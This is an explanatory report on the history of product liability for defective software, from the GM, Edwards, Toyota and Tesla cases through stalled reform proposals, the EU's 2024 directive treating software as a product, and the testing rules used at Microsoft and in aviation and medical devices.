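In August 1987 Ford Lewis was driving a Chevrolet pickup he had bought two days earlier. By his account, the engine stalled in an Alabama intersection. A loaded log truck hit the pickup, injuring Lewis and killing his seven-year-old grandson. The family blamed a memory chip that held the settings for the fuel system, and sued under Alabama's version of product liability. General Motors replied that the engine had been running and that Lewis had driven carelessly. One of its computer experts testified that every chip went through tests and safety checks.

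The jury awarded Lewis $75,000 and the boy's mother $15 million in punitive damages, the only kind that Alabama allows for a death. The Supreme Court of Alabama upheld the verdict in *General Motors Corp. v. Johnston* (1992) but cut the $15 million to $7.5 million. The trial judge had found that GM knew about the stalling before it put the truck on sale. GM later redesigned the chip, but dealers fitted the new one only if a customer complained, and GM warned no one else. Replacing the chip in all 600,000 or so vehicles at $70 each would have cost $42 million. The trial judge, who knew of no other lawsuits over the chip, calculated that GM would be about $27 million better off paying the $15 million than replacing the chips. Cutting the award to $7.5 million raised that saving to about $34.5 million.

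According to *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp* (Court of Appeals of Washington, 2009), heart monitors made by Edwards Lifesciences, a Californian company, contained leftover code from an earlier model that could switch off the safeguard against an overheating catheter. The company's principal software designer described the bug in a memo in July 1998. In 2002 a catheter caught fire during an operation in Japan, just after the surgeons had taken it out of the patient. Edwards decided not to recall the monitors or warn hospitals, but to delete the code whenever a monitor came in for repair.

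In October 2004 Paramjit Singh had heart bypass surgery at a hospital in Everett, Washington. The hospital owned eleven heart monitors made by Edwards Lifesciences, which had fixed a software fault in three of them. The surgeons used one of the other eight, and its catheter burned Singh's heart so badly that he needed a transplant. The anti-rejection drugs then caused blood cancer. Edwards admitted liability but argued that the hospital shared the blame because it had used a defective cable. In 2008 a jury put 99.9 percent of the fault on Edwards and awarded Singh's family $31.75 million, plus $8.35 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to reduce the award, saying that the company "chose to cross their fingers and roll the dice", according to HeraldNet's *Jury’s $40 million award stands in cooked-heart case*. The appeals court also upheld the award.

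Both juries punished a company for staying silent about a fault it had found. Edwards's own designer had identified the bug six years before Singh's operation, and his memo helped to prove malice. Timberline also had a memo about a bug before it sold its bidding software to Mortenson, but the licence capped what the company owed. A manufacturer without such a cap has a strong reason to act on what its engineers find, but also some reason to keep them from recording it.

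### Toyota and Tesla

The jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* had to judge competing readings of a program. The GM and Edwards juries did not, because GM's jury heard from a mechanical engineer who had never helped design the kind of chip at issue, and Edwards admitted its fault.

In September 2007, Jean Bookout's Toyota Camry accelerated out of control in Oklahoma. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist, led a team that examined Toyota's source code for the victims' lawyers, and he wrote a report of more than 750 pages. It focused partly on the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps temporary data. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite other data and stop part of the program. *Toyota's Killer Firmware*, a Slashdot post by Smerta, lists some of the alleged mistakes. Barr said Toyota's engineers had left about 350 functions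 out of their calculation of how much stack the program would use, and had not monitored the stack while the car was running. He testified that a critical part of the program had probably stopped working, which left the throttle open. NASA engineers had looked for a fault of this kind in Toyota's cars and had not found one.

In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's family. Toyota then settled on confidential terms before the jurors could consider punitive damages.

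The largest award came in August 2025, over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

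The plaintiffs sued over Autopilot's design and Tesla's failure to warn drivers about the system's limits. They argued that Tesla let drivers rely on Autopilot in places where it was unsafe, so they did not need to find a bug. Jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible (Claims Journal, 2026). Its share of the compensation was $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*, 2026).

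Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages when the jury had mainly blamed the driver. Tesla goes further, saying that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect. Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that in November the company was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict. The victims' side answers that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

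A plaintiffs' lawyers' association has told the court that awards like the one against Tesla encourage companies to make safer products. Its brief responds to the claim that such awards put a "tax" on innovation (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Lawmakers may also help Tesla. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in a Senate committee in March, but its sponsor can bring it back.

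If the verdict stands, it will show that a company can owe hundreds of millions of dollars for an accident that was mostly its customer's fault. That would interest AI developers, whose products often cause harm through a careless or malicious user. But a car struck McGee's victims, and in all five cases a physical machine injured someone. The company that paid had sold the machine along with its code, so the courts could treat the truck, the monitor or the car as the product and did not have to decide whether the code was one too.

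### Proving that the code was to blame

A plaintiff who clears the legal barriers still has to show that the code was faulty and that the fault caused the injury. In a negligence claim, she must also show that the programmers were careless, which is hard to judge because programmers have no licence and no agreed standard of care. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association does publish voluntary coding guidelines for car companies, and Barr testified that Toyota's program broke them tens of thousands of times. But many violations are harmless, so a juror cannot easily tell what such a number means.

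A bug doesn't prove carelessness either. A program with 60 on/off settings has more than a billion billion combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need over 36,000 years to try them all. Timing adds more possibilities. The operator in Tyler triggered the Therac-25 bug because she corrected her entry quickly, and a tester who typed more slowly would have missed it.

The defendant also holds most of the evidence. The plaintiff usually needs a court order to see the source code, which the company will want to keep secret, and then has to pay specialists to read it. In the Tesla case, the victims' lawyers hired a specialist to recover data that Tesla had said it could not find from the car's computer. Few lawyers would take on this expense in a case over a minor injury such as a broken wrist.

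The South Carolina Supreme Court's decision in *Graves v. CAS Medical Systems, Inc.* (2012) shows how such a claim can fail. India Graves, a premature triplet, died at home in April 2004, aged six months, while connected to a monitor that should have sounded an alarm if her breathing or heartbeat slowed. Her parents said they never heard it. They sued the manufacturer in strict liability for a defective design, arguing that the program was "spaghetti code", with so many jumps from one part to another that the signal to sound the alarm was lost.

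The monitor's records contradicted the parents. A separate microphone listened for the alarm, and the log showed that the alarm had sounded for each of the 23 events recorded in 13 minutes. India's doctor, himself a father of triplets, believed that her exhausted parents had slept through it. Three software experts blamed the code, though none had tested it much, and one said he had spent half an hour "just thumbing through it". They dismissed the log because the parents said the alarm had failed, which was what the experts had to prove.

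The judges excluded all three opinions. They held that an expert who reasons by elimination must give objective grounds for thinking the other explanations highly improbable. This is a demanding test, since a civil jury only has to find the plaintiff's explanation more likely than not. Without experts the parents had no evidence of a defect, so the manufacturer won without a trial. The South Carolina Supreme Court was probably right on these facts, so *Graves* is weaker evidence about honest software claims in general than about what a court will expect from their experts.

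Two years earlier the same court had thrown out an $18 million verdict against Ford over the cruise control in its Explorer. Abnormal Use's *South Carolina Supreme Court Reverses $18 Million Products Liability Verdict* (2010) reports that the court accepted Ford's objections to one expert's qualifications, to another's theory of electromagnetic interference, and to evidence that other Explorers had suddenly accelerated. The Alabama judges, by contrast, had let the jury in the GM case see 251 reports of stalling in other vehicles, so the state where a victim sues can matter as much as the quality of the code.

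Barr's evidence in the Toyota case was much more thorough than that of the Graves experts, but it also drew criticism. One engineer who studied his published testimony and slides objected that almost all substantial programs contain bugs, and that there are so many ways to write a program that an expert can always find something to criticise. A jury that hears a long list of faults may assume that one of them caused the crash, even if nobody has connected any of them to it. This is a serious objection to the verdict, but the jurors also had Bookout's own account and skid marks that her lawyers presented as evidence that she had been braking. They had to decide only what was more likely than not, and a verdict can be reasonable by that standard even if an engineer would not accept it as a diagnosis.

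### Judging how software fails

Choi (2019), in *Crashworthy Code*, suggests a way around some of these problems. He thinks that nobody can write code that never crashes, and that making companies pay whenever their code crashes would delay useful machines without improving the software. His alternative comes from car cases of the late 1960s. Carmakers used to argue that they had no duty to design cars for collisions, because colliding was not a car's intended use. In 1968 a federal appeals court rejected that argument in a case about a Chevrolet Corvair whose steering column had struck the driver's head. The court held that collisions were foreseeable, so the company had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they caused.

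Choi would apply this idea to machines that software controls. A court would ask whether the manufacturer had built in enough fault tolerance, meaning the ability to stay safe when some of the code fails, rather than whether the programmers should have caught a bug. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, judges would inspect the code for reasonable fault-tolerance techniques.

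The proposal fits most of these cases well. The Therac-25 would fail the test because the company had left out hardware that could stop the beam. Edwards's monitor had a safeguard, but leftover code in the monitor could disable it. The monitor in *Graves* would probably pass, since it had a second alarm, a microphone to check both, and lights that flashed if neither sounded. Manufacturers would also know what to test. They could make parts of the program fail and see whether the machine stopped safely, which is far more manageable than looking for every bug.

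But victims would still need experts to prove that the software had failed and a better safeguard would have prevented the injury. Choi's test also fits the Tesla case less well, because the victims complained about what Autopilot allowed a driver to do and did not need to show that its code had crashed. Many complaints against chatbots are similar.

### Has defective software ever produced a verdict?

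An Alabama jury blamed the settings on GM's chip long before 1999, yet lawyers and academics have often said that defective software has never produced a product liability verdict. Turner and Richardson (1999), in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability*, wrote that strict liability had "yet to be applied to software products" and predicted that it would be. Turner had co-written the standard investigation of the Therac-25 accidents. Alexander, on the Drug and Device Law blog, also reported no such published decisions as of 2017.

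By 2013, GM, Edwards and Toyota had all lost product liability cases because of their code. But no appeals court seems to have held that a program, considered apart from its machine, is a defective product. The Alabama judges in the GM case never discussed that question, Edwards had conceded liability, Toyota settled before an appeal, and Tesla's appeal is undecided.

*Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars* (Rustad, 2023) proposes strict liability for companies that supply software to driverless cars, including those that never sell a car. Under existing law, an injured pedestrian has a much clearer claim against the carmaker than against the firm that wrote the car's code.

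No published verdict appears to have held the maker of freestanding software strictly liable for an injury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held two such makers, Meta and YouTube, liable for harm to a user's health, but under negligence law, and they have appealed. In early 2023 a forecaster could fairly have said that makers of freestanding software had not lost a case of this kind. It would have been wrong to say that juries never blamed code, because a jury had done so more than thirty years earlier.

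The small number of verdicts is a poor measure of how much harm software does. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI or other data-driven product reportedly failed and caused harm. Their first example is a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One man went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. Cases in which people lose money, housing or benefits to a faulty program do not resemble those that juries have decided.

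Verdicts and published decisions leave out the claims that companies settled. A company has most reason to settle a claim it expects to lose, so the published decisions probably include too many weak claims like *Graves*. But a settlement does not prove that the code was defective. After the $3 million Oklahoma verdict, the only one that found Toyota's code at fault, Toyota began settling hundreds of other lawsuits over sudden acceleration, mostly on private terms.

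## Why did decades of warnings and reform proposals change so little?

Lawyers have warned for decades that software makers would soon have to pay for faulty code. In 1977, Chandler's *Computer Transactions* explored the legal theories under which a court might hold computer makers and users liable, and suggested how dealers and users could reduce that risk. Susan Nycum published an article on liability for malfunctioning programs in 1979, and Michael Gemignani published one in 1981 that listed several near-disasters caused by computers. But in 1979, a federal judge in New Jersey rejected a customer's attempt to sue a computer company for "computer malpractice". According to Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, American courts have almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the professional standards they apply to doctors and lawyers.

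### Forecasts that came half true

*Computer Software and Strict Products Liability* (1983), in the *San Diego Law Review*, began with a Japanese factory worker crushed to death by a robot. The accident was apparently his own fault, but the article expected computers to injure more people. It favoured strict liability because an injured person who knew nothing about computers would struggle to find one programmer's mistake among thousands of instructions. Some courts had treated electricity as a product although it has no physical form, and the article suggested they could do the same with programs. A footnote, citing Gemignani, mentioned that computer companies were beginning to put disclaimers in their contracts.

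*Software Product Liability* (Levy and Bell, 1990) predicted that vendors would face more lawsuits, with consequences that "could be catastrophic", but Levy and Bell admitted that few such cases had gone through the courts. Their three examples were the Therac-25 radiation machine, a truck with computer-controlled brakes, and a construction company that blamed a spreadsheet bug for a bid that was $245,000 too low.

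Levy and Bell were right about liability for faulty software in machines. Juries later awarded punitive damages against General Motors and Edwards Lifesciences over faulty code, and Toyota also lost a verdict. But their prediction about spreadsheets was wrong. When the contractor Mortenson brought a very similar claim over its hospital bid, the software licence capped what it could recover. Levy and Bell had seen that vendors might avoid liability this way, and nearly half of their article explained how to reduce the risk, mostly through contract terms. Vendors who followed that advice made the liability they had predicted less likely.

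Scott was more cautious in 2008, although he subtitled his article "Has the Time Finally Come?" He thought tort law was moving towards allowing claims over some security flaws, but expected the economic loss rule to go on blocking most claims over stolen data. He also thought courts might blame the hacker's crime instead of the vendor's mistake. His forecast has held up best. In 2025 a judge allowed negligence claims over the MOVEit data theft to proceed, but awarded no damages.

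In the five-part series *Bad Code*, Chong (2013) looked back at the early warnings of catastrophic lawsuits and concluded that "history has gone the other way". She did not predict that courts would change course by themselves. She wanted Congress and the courts to act together, and reported that some experts thought only a "digital Pearl Harbor" would make the government regulate. Scott had similarly suggested that a major corporate failure caused by defective security software might persuade Congress to act.

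The CrowdStrike outage came close to that description, although no hacker was involved. Musser notes that it happened when interest in a federal liability law was already growing again. Congress still did not pass one.

Commentators have continued to predict change. In 2019 Choi wrote that software's "halcyon days are numbered" because of self-driving cars, delivery drones and networked medical devices. The Tesla verdict supports him, but juries had been blaming code in machines for decades. More recently Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that software developers "may not be free from tort liability for much longer". The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube will be the best evidence that he is right about software that isn't built into a machine, if the verdict survives the appeals.

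Some of these authors advised companies that wanted to avoid lawsuits, and others wanted the law to change. Both groups had reason to emphasise signs that liability was coming, so a forecaster should give little weight to how many warnings there were.

### Congress protects the vendors

Congress passed one law about faulty code, and it helped the companies that had written the code. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of each year, so people feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. Technology companies expected a wave of lawsuits, and in July 1999 President Clinton signed the Y2K Act.

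Under the Y2K Act, anyone planning to sue over a Y2K failure first had to notify the company, which had 30 days to respond and another 60 to fix the fault if it agreed to do so. For these failures, the Act wrote the economic loss rule into federal law by restricting tort claims for purely financial loss. It also required courts to enforce most contract terms that limited liability, such as licence disclaimers, and capped punitive damages against small businesses. It did not apply to injury claims, and it covered only failures that occurred before 2003.

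In the same month, a national body that drafts model laws for the states approved the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. It would have confirmed that customers are bound by licence terms they see only after paying. The American Law Institute had withdrawn from an earlier version of the project, and consumer groups, librarians, many state attorneys general and some large software customers opposed the final one. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Several other states, including Iowa and North Carolina, passed laws to protect their residents from it, and in 2003 its sponsors stopped promoting it. Its defeat did little for customers, because courts had already given sellers much of what they wanted in *ProCD* and *Mortenson*.

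In 2009 the American Law Institute proposed principles for software contracts under which a seller would promise that its program had no serious hidden defects that it knew about. No licence could cancel that promise. Mortenson could have relied on such a rule, because Timberline had described the bug in a memo before the sale. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, usually rivals, jointly objected. The institute approved the principles anyway, but they do not bind courts, and few judges have followed them.

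### Proposals for vendor liability

Scott recounts that the National Academy of Sciences suggested in 2002 that Congress expose software vendors to more liability for security breaches. By 2008 Congress had not considered such a bill. A 2009 review by the Obama administration, quoted in *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (Beard, Ford and colleagues, 2010), listed liability among several possible incentives. It suggested either reducing liability for companies that improved their security or increasing it for those with poor security, but did not choose between them.

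In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to recommend a national strategy, made a more specific proposal. It wanted a law making the company that puts a finished product on the market liable for damage when attackers exploit a flaw the company knew about and had not fixed. This would have given companies a reason to act on bug reports quickly, but less reason to look for bugs, since liability depended on knowing about a flaw. Congress adopted many of the commission's other recommendations, including the creation of a national cyber director, but not this one.

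In March 2023 the Biden administration went further in its National Cybersecurity Strategy, asking Congress for a law that would stop software companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that followed recognised methods for developing secure software would receive a safe harbour, meaning legal protection if something still went wrong. The administration did not want to make open source developers liable when a company used their code in its product.

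The administration then consulted legal scholars about how such a law should work. Congress had not voted on one when the administration left office in January 2025.

The safe harbour was the hardest part to design. A vendor would want a clear list of steps that would protect it from liability, but a list detailed enough to apply in court could soon be out of date. A general duty to take reasonable care would last longer, but companies would not know in advance whether they had met it. Congress would also have had to override parts of fifty states' contract and tort law.

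No strong lobby pushed for reform, either. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives had to certify their companies' financial controls and faced heavy fines or prison for knowingly certifying something false. Those controls ran on software whose makers promised very little, yet Scott noted that publicly traded companies had not joined together to demand more from their vendors. This was probably because the largest could get better terms for themselves, as General Electric did in a contract that held one of its software vendors responsible for quality. The plumbing firm had no such bargaining power, and losing a month's invoices would not have led it to lobby for reform.

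Chong contrasts this with car safety. In 1966, after Ralph Nader's campaign, Congress gave a federal agency the power to set safety standards for cars, and over the following decades the courts held carmakers liable for injuries in crashes. A dangerous car usually threatens to injure someone, but software includes everything from video games to aircraft navigation, which made it harder to campaign for one set of software rules.

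### Industry's case against liability

The software industry's main argument is that nobody can write a large program without bugs. Chong cites an estimate of 20 to 30 bugs in every 1,000 lines of commercial code. At that rate, Windows XP, which had at least 40 million lines, would have had between 800,000 and 1.2 million bugs. If a company had to pay for every loss its bugs caused, it might release fewer products, or release them later and at a higher price.

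Chong accepts the first part of this argument but not the conclusion. She cites data from 40 million security scans by Qualys, in which 10 percent of vulnerabilities accounted for 90 percent of the exposure. Some of the most common vulnerabilities, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, are entirely preventable. A company can therefore make its software much safer without making it perfect. Cross and Humphrey, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, made a stronger claim to the Federal Trade Commission in *High-Tech Warranty Project*. They called the idea that nobody can produce good software "demonstrably incorrect" and argued that suppliers should give the same warranties on software as on other products.

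A related worry is that liability would slow innovation. Beard and colleagues cite research attributing about two-thirds of the acceleration in American productivity in the late 1990s to information technology, and warn against discouraging an industry that contributes so much. Ball thinks tort liability could bring the industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". The productivity figure shows how much growth a badly designed rule could put at risk, but not that liability would slow innovation. Neither argument includes an estimate of how much innovation the present rules make possible.

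Beard and colleagues make a better argument, based on who controls the risk. A driver never touches the code in her brakes, so they think strict liability may suit such software. Someone who runs a program on her own computer chooses it, sets it up and decides whether to install updates. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, she would have less reason to take care. This argument applies to a customer who ignored a security update for a year, but not to the people whose records were in MOVEit, who had no control over the program.

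Alexander also objects to strict liability because software often takes over work that people used to do, such as reading X-rays, and the law judges people by whether they acted reasonably. Under strict liability, a program could be judged more harshly than the radiologist it replaced, even if it made fewer mistakes.

Turner and Richardson concluded that strict liability would also be hard to apply, because there is no reliable way to tell manufacturing defects from design defects in software. A programmer who fails to follow a design has arguably created a manufacturing defect, like a bad bolt in a truck, while a mistake in the design itself is a design defect.

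Most of these are arguments against strict liability, and they are much weaker against negligence, which already excuses a company that took reasonable care. Musser contrasts CrowdStrike's conduct with that of Linkos Group, whose accounting software carried NotPetya, and writes that Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped such skilled, state-backed hackers. But Ukraine's cyberpolice chief said in 2017 that the company had ignored repeated warnings about its security. A negligence trial would examine that dispute. The Solarium and Biden proposals did not make vendors pay regardless of care, so industry's strongest objections largely did not apply to them. But negligence trials are slow, and a company can spend millions proving that it was careful.

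### Europe decides that software is a product

The European Union has settled by statute whether software counts as a product under product liability law, a question American courts are still arguing about. Since 1985 EU members have had a common rule that producers must pay for injuries from defective products, whether or not they were careless, but the directive that set the rule did not make clear whether it covered software. In October 2024 the EU replaced it with Directive 2024/2853, which does cover software. National governments must write the new directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

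Article 4 of the directive counts software as a product, along with electricity. The directive's preamble lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers. Some American commentators wrongly say that the directive excludes AI. The preamble also counts software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service. Free and open source software is exempt if developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

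The directive also removes several obstacles that American plaintiffs face. A company cannot use a licence to exclude or limit this liability. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a claimant may only have to show they were likely. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability if a defect in its product also contributed to the damage.

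Companies keep one defence that partly addresses the argument about unavoidable bugs. They can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It will not protect a company that missed a defect only because it did not look for it.

But the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. The hiker who followed the app off a cliff could claim in Europe, but the plumbing firm could not claim for its invoices, and neither Delta nor Mortenson could have recovered its losses. European product liability law lets businesses recover no more for purely financial loss than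 the economic loss rule does.

The preamble also distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. A European court may therefore have to decide whether a dangerous chatbot answer is a software defect or merely information, much as the Ninth Circuit did with the mushroom book.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. It could also have helped people with losses outside the product rules, such as a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory program. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that loses its files to an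 AI-built worm will therefore have to prove its case under its own country's fault rules, without that presumption.

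## What made software companies test, if not the courts?

In February 2002 Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months and had its programmers search the code for security flaws. No court had ordered this, and Microsoft's licences left customers with little to claim if a flaw hurt them. Over the next two years the company turned the search into a permanent set of checks that nearly all its products had to pass before release. Weak liability evidently did not stop Microsoft from testing its freestanding software. The people who ran the programme have explained why Microsoft did it, although they had a stake in how the story was told.

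### The worms of 2001

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to a news report that Microsoft cites on its blog. Nimda followed in September. Both worms attacked Internet Information Services, Microsoft's program for running websites. A senior analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises large companies on technology, recommended that businesses consider switching to another product. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that the Windows division then held conference calls with key customers. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms made some customers reconsider using the program.

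Microsoft already had a team of two or three people who were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the flaws they found. Steve Lipner, who ran it, called this a "completely naive approach" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In October 2001 the group building .NET, a set of tools for programmers, found security bugs serious enough that it stopped development, trained its staff and looked for more. Lipner and his colleagues proposed doing the same for Windows.

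On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees in a memo that when they had to choose between new features and security, "we need to choose security" (full text in The Register, *MS' highest priority must be security*, 2002). His reasons included recent viruses, the terrorist attacks of 11 September and the risk that people would not buy new products they didn't trust. He also wrote that a flaw in one product could damage the reputation of the whole company.

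The memo does not mention lawsuits. That is weak evidence, since a company would be unwise to discuss its legal exposure in an email to every employee. But Lipner, looking back about a decade later, talked about "a lot of embarrassment and a lot of customer upset" and also did not mention legal claims.

### Stopping work on Windows

Lipner told a conference in July 2002 that the search had involved about 8,500 employees and taken 1,400 to 1,500 person-years. MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) reports that a financial vice-president put the cost at about $100 million, which Lipner thought was somewhat low. Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002) says the halt lasted 10 to 12 weeks. Scott Charney, a Microsoft security executive, told PBS that 11,000 developers had stopped work and that the company had spent more than $200 million on securing Windows Server 2003. His figures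 are higher probably because he was counting more products and a longer period. He offered them as proof that industry would improve security without being forced to.

Lipner remembered the two months as chaotic, with his team barely ahead of the developers it was training. Everyone who had contributed code to the new server version of Windows had to recheck their code and sign a statement that it was secure, so that if somebody later found a flaw, the company could ask the person responsible how it had got there.

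Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread through Microsoft's products in 2003. The next year Lipner's group asked the company's leaders to make the checks compulsory. By his account, the meeting ended early after Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, said "we're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore". The requirement took effect on 1 July 2004.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

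*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what the rules required at each stage. When a team began planning a product, a central security group assigned it an adviser. While designing the product, the team had to do threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want from each component, how they could reach it and what would stop them. While writing the code, programmers ran tools that scan for common mistakes, reviewed one another's work and used fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed data to see whether it breaks. Once the product was working, the whole team spent a period doing only security reviews and tests.

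The central group carried out a Final Security Review two to six months before the product was finished. It questioned the team, rechecked bugs the team had judged harmless and tried to break into major products. Lipner and Howard did not expect this to find every remaining flaw. Reviewers who found a pattern of flaws could send the team back to an earlier stage. The process applied to software that would handle personal data, connect to a network or be used inside an organisation. Microsoft exempted products such as games for very young children.

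Windows Server 2003 was the first version of Windows to go through most of these steps. By Microsoft's count, it needed nine security bulletins rated critical or important in its first 320 days on sale, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server over the same length of time, a fall of about three-quarters. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a smaller fall of about three-fifths, from 62 bulletins before the new process to 24 after it. Microsoft had issued only one bulletin in two years for the new version of the web server software that Code Red had attacked. Microsoft later said Windows Vista was on track to have about half as many vulnerabilities as the version of Windows XP before it.

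Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to claim that the process had worked. Bulletin counts are weak evidence because one bulletin can cover several flaws, and the number that outsiders find depends on how hard they look. Tests by Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, are better evidence because he ran the same kind of attack on successive versions of Office. Lipner said that Kaminsky's fuzzing had found almost 100 bugs in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010. The improvement was probably real, though nobody can say exactly how much each step contributed.

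### Lipner's case against lawsuits

Lipner now runs SAFECode, an industry body that promotes secure software development. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (2024), an article for the legal site Lawfare, he argues that liability is the wrong tool. He writes that a vendor selling insecure software will face "customer and press complaints", as Microsoft did in the early 2000s, and may lose business. But customers also complain if a vendor delays a product to look for flaws, because they want the new features. At some point the vendor has to decide that the program is secure enough.

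Lipner was responding to a proposal by James Dempsey for the law that the Biden administration wanted. Dempsey's proposal would make a company liable if its software had any of a list of basic flaws, and protect it if it had followed the best development practices. Lipner accepts that a few flaws, such as passwords that users can't change, are easy to avoid. He argues that most aren't, because programmers can make the same type of mistake in countless forms and scanning tools miss some of them. He predicts an "avalanche" of lawsuits in which plaintiffs treat every flaw as proof that the vendor was careless, and money goes to lawyers and expert witnesses instead of engineers.

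His account of Microsoft's motives is first-hand, but his prediction about lawsuits is a guess, and his employer's members would be among the defendants. He concedes that market pressure works poorly when customers cannot tell secure software from insecure software. To address this, he would make vendors publish their development processes in detail, so that customers and independent researchers can compare them.

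### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation has the strictest testing rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft's design before anyone can sell it, and manufacturers usually show that the software is acceptable by following an industry standard, DO-178C. The standard sorts software into five levels according to what could happen if it failed. The number of objectives a program has to meet ranges from none, if its failure would have no effect on safety, to 71, if its failure could cause a crash. For some objectives, someone other than the programmer has to check the code.

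At the highest level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft is flying low with its wheels up. Three tests would show that the warning sounds when the aircraft is low with its wheels up, and stays silent when it is low with its wheels down or high with its wheels up. A decision with ten conditions needs at least eleven tests, and an aircraft's software contains many thousands of decisions.

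Even this does not guarantee safety. In 2018 and 2019, 346 people died in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX after a flight-control program, relying on a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The program did what Boeing had specified. Boeing had underestimated how dangerous it would be for the program to activate unnecessarily, and testing a program against its specification does not reveal mistakes in the specification.

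The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Since 1997 it has required manufacturers to analyse the risks of most devices and to validate their software, which means showing with evidence that it does what patients and doctors need. For many devices, the manufacturer must send the FDA a description of that testing before sale. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to supply a list of the software components and a plan for dealing with newly discovered vulnerabilities.

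FDA reviewers mostly read a manufacturer's documents and do not test the code themselves. The agency found that software failures caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, and that in 192 of those 242 cases the manufacturer had introduced the fault while changing the software after the first sale. The FDA's rules were in force when Edwards Lifesciences left a known fault in its heart monitors, but they did not prevent Paramjit Singh's injury.

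### Orders after a breach

No federal agency sets general testing rules for office or consumer software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used that power when poor security put customers' data at risk. The Atlantic Council's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* reviewed such cases from 2002 to 2024. In eleven of them, the FTC complained that the company had failed to test or audit its systems. For example, the FTC said that TRENDnet, which sold internet-connected cameras, had not tested its software by feeding it random or invalid data, a technique known as fuzzing.

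Most companies settle with the FTC and accept an order that lasts twenty years, with an outside assessment every two years. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it was too vague to enforce, and the FTC began writing more specific ones. Kosseff, Fenske and colleagues (2025), in *How FTC Data Security Cases Inform the Development of Legally Accountable Software*, found that the later orders were tailored to the failure that had led to each complaint. Twelve of the fourteen later orders in the Atlantic Council's sample require penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and only three require code review. Lipner and Howard of Microsoft had written that threat modelling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing were much more thorough than penetration testing, which they used mainly to judge whether a product was ready.

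The FTC is too small a threat to explain much testing. R Street Institute's *The Quest for Reasonable Security Part 3* uses a broader definition and counts 89 data-security cases since 2000, which is still only a few a year in an industry with many thousands of companies. The FTC also usually acts after something has gone wrong. An order can force one company to test in future, but it doesn't bind others.

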